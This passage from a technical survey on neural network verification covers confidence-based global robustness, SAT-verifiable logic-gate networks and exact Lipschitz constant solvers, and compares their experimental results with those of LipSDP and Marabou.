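To avoid the wide strips of ties that global robustness would otherwise force on a classifier, one can exempt inputs where the classifier is unsure. For a threshold κ, the condition becomes:

if the confidence at x exceeds κ and x̄ is within ε of x, then x and x̄ have the same class.

Only x needs high confidence. The classifier now needs a strip of low confidence around each class boundary instead of a strip of exact ties. Such low-confidence strips occur naturally in trained networks.

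Athavale and colleagues introduced a definition of this kind in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024). They measure confidence with softmax, which turns the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Their solver approximates softmax with constraints it can handle, so it may report violations that do not exist, and the error grows with the number of classes. They reported running times below 60 seconds for most instances. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), Kresse, Yu and colleagues could not reproduce these times and sometimes needed minutes.

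Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, avoid softmax by defining confidence as the gap between the largest and second-largest outputs. For a given class, they compute the minimal globally robust bound, the smallest κ such that every input classified with confidence above κ keeps its class under all permitted perturbations. A MILP cannot express this "for all" condition directly, so their tool VHAGaR searches for the most confident input that some permitted perturbation can misclassify. That input's confidence is the bound, up to rounding.

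For example, take a classifier with the outputs N(x) and 0, where N is the two-input example network, and let ε = 1/4. The confidence in class 1 is N(x), which is 1 at (7/4, 5/4). At (2, 1), which is 1/4 away, the two classes tie. The output of N never changes by more than 4ε = 1 over this distance, so the minimal bound is κ = 1. In general, if no output changes by more than δ within distance ε, the gap between two outputs changes by at most 2δ, so κ = 2δ is always a valid bound.

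VHAGaR also covers perturbations such as rotating an image or blackening a square, which often make the program smaller. For example, if a node depends only on pixels outside the blackened square, it has the same value in both copies, so one binary variable can serve for both. To find good lower bounds early, the tool runs a gradient search from many starting images at once, changing both the images and their perturbations.

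The 2024 tests used networks with 20 to 2,077 nodes for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with a three-hour limit. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds on κ was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. In one MNIST example, VHAGaR found the exact bound for a blackened 3 × 3 square, while methods that only sample images returned a third of the correct value or less, so misclassifications still occur above their threshold.

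A threshold can also be so high that no input reaches it, which makes the guarantee vacuous. This happens, for example, if the perturbation can turn any image into any other.

### Networks of logic gates

One can also train a network that is easier to check, rather than improve the solver. Logic-gate networks replace weighted sums and ReLUs with two-input Boolean gates, such as "and" or "exclusive or". During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of the 16 possible operations, and afterwards it keeps one of them. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose gates output the most ones. Its confidence is that class's share of all the ones.

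Kresse and colleagues encode two copies of such a network, together with the input closeness and confidence conditions, as one Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when the property fails. They represent each numerical feature as a row of bits in which larger values have more ones, and count two values as close if at most ε bits differ. A standard SAT solver can then decide whether the property holds without real arithmetic or relaxation.

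They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tabular data sets with 7 to 16 features, for tasks such as predicting income or credit risk. To find the smallest safe κ to within 0.05, they repeated the check in a binary search with a limit of eight hours. In the fairness checks, where only gender or ethnicity may change, every search finished except those for most German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. The number of output gates affected the running time far more than the number of gates in earlier layers.

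For robustness on the Adult income data, the thresholds for ε = 4 and ε = 5 were so high that no valid input reached them. Kresse and colleagues explicitly checked whether any valid input could reach the thresholds, which Athavale and colleagues did not do.

The global check is still coNP-complete when networks are restricted to gates, because enough layers of two-input gates can compute any Boolean formula. The restriction makes the input space finite and lets SAT solvers process the problem directly. However, it also makes the inputs coarser, and so far the approach has verified global properties only on small tabular tasks.

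### Exact Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz solver needs only one copy of the network, because the constant is the largest dual norm of a gradient. Jordan and Dimakis turned this into a MILP called LipMIP in 2020. It contains the usual constraints for the node values and also the steps of backpropagation, which computes the gradient from the output back to the input. At each node, backpropagation multiplies a number g by the node's state a. This product of two unknowns would normally be nonlinear, but a is 0 or 1. If g lies between G₁ and G₂, the constraints

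G₁·a ≤ w ≤ G₂·a and g − G₂·(1 − a) ≤ w ≤ g − G₁·(1 − a)

force w = a·g. LipMIP is exact for d₁ and d∞ on a bounded region if the network is in general position.

Jordan and Dimakis tested it on networks with 784 inputs and 60 hidden nodes that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, in boxes of size 0.1 around an image. It took 69 seconds on average. For networks with 10 inputs and 70 hidden nodes on the unit cube, it took 39 seconds. Two faster methods overestimated the exact values. Relaxing the binary variables gave bounds that were 39% too high for the digit networks and 362% too high for the others. Multiplying the norms of the layers gave bounds that were 213% and 997% too high.

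*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) introduced a different approach, which splits the input space, for ReLU networks and all p-norms. The solver treats the derivative of an undecided ReLU node as an unknown number between 0 and 1, and computes an interval for every entry of the gradient. It then takes the largest absolute value in each interval, and the dual norm of these values is an upper bound on the dual norm of the gradient. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the approach to every continuous piecewise linear network.

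For the two-input example network, the gradient is (a − 2b, a + 2b), where a and b are the derivatives of the two nodes. If both are undecided, the absolute values of its entries are at most 2 and 3, so the bound for d∞ is 5. The solver then splits on the first node. For a = 1, these values are at most 1 and 3, and for a = 0, they are at most 2 and 2. Both cases give a bound of 4, which is the exact constant. The derivatives are between 0 and 1 even if the inputs are unbounded, so this method works on the whole input space, where the MILP encodings fail.

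Splittgerber computed global constants for d₂ on three tabular data sets. The tests also included MaxMin networks, whose nodes come in pairs that output the larger and the smaller of two weighted sums. LipSDP, a widely used method based on semidefinite programming, served as a comparison:

| Data set | Layer sizes | Activation | Exact constant | Time | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 11.21 | 21 s | 11.22 |
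| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 6 min | 8.83 |
| Wine | 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 37 s | 1.84 |
| Wine | 11, 12, 12, 1 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2.4 s | 2.87 |
| Wine | 11, 24, 24, 1 | ReLU | unfinished | over 12 h | 1.19 |
| Wine | 11, 24, 24, 1 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 6 min | 4.70 |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 10,802 | 11 h | 5,895 |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | MaxMin | unfinished | over 24 h | 9,946 |

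Six of the eight computations finished. The exact solver also exposed errors in LipSDP, which should never return a value below the true constant. For the bike-sharing ReLU network, LipSDP returned about half the true constant because the numerical optimisation had not converged properly. One variant of LipSDP also returned 1.30 for the smaller wine network, whose exact constant is 1.74.

The solver is much faster when the inputs are restricted to a small box. For the larger MaxMin wine network, the constant on the box where all coordinates lie between −0.1 and 0.1 is 3.32, and the solver finds it in 5 seconds. Between −0.4 and 0.4, the constant is 4.12 and the solver takes 136 seconds. Between −1 and 1, the constant already equals the global one, 4.23, and the solver takes about as long as it does for the whole space.

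### Local robustness and the worst case

Tools for local robustness can handle far larger networks than tools for global robustness. The VNN-COMP benchmarks, which mostly concern small regions around single inputs, have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The largest network in the global experiments above has fewer than 10,000 nodes. The local and global problems are both coNP-complete, so their complexity class does not explain this difference.

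The number of unstable nodes explains much more. Fukuda and colleagues varied how many input coordinates could change in a network with 2,068 ReLU nodes over both copies:

| Share of inputs that may change | Unstable nodes on average | Solved by branching, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 17 | 41 |
| 1/4 | 36 | 40 |
| 1/2 | 83 | 35 |
| all | 406 | 24 |

The network is the same in every row, but the number of unstable nodes grows 24-fold. A local check also needs only one copy of the network.

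The hardness theorems concern only the worst case, which need not occur among the networks people train. For the abalone ReLU network, region enumeration gives an upper bound of about 2.6 billion linear regions, but ExLipBaB finished in 21 seconds. It can discard many regions together when their common upper bound is too low. Trained networks may also have far fewer regions than the bound on their number. Boetius and Leue, citing work by Hanin and Rolnick, suggest this as a reason why verifying global properties has become feasible.

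The theorems on approximation are also compatible with good results on particular networks. LipSDP came within 0.1% of the exact constant for the abalone ReLU network. But the theorems show that such accuracy cannot be relied on in general, and without an exact solver one often cannot tell how loose a given bound is.

Running time grows steeply, as one would expect for a coNP-complete problem. The two-copy MILP took 74 seconds for 32 hidden nodes and more than a day for 64. But the rate of growth also depends on the activation function, even though ReLU and MaxMin networks can simulate each other with only a constant factor more nodes and so have the same worst-case complexity. When the width of the wine networks doubled from 12 to 24, the time for MaxMin rose from 2.4 seconds to six minutes, while the time for ReLU rose from 37 seconds to more than 12 hours.
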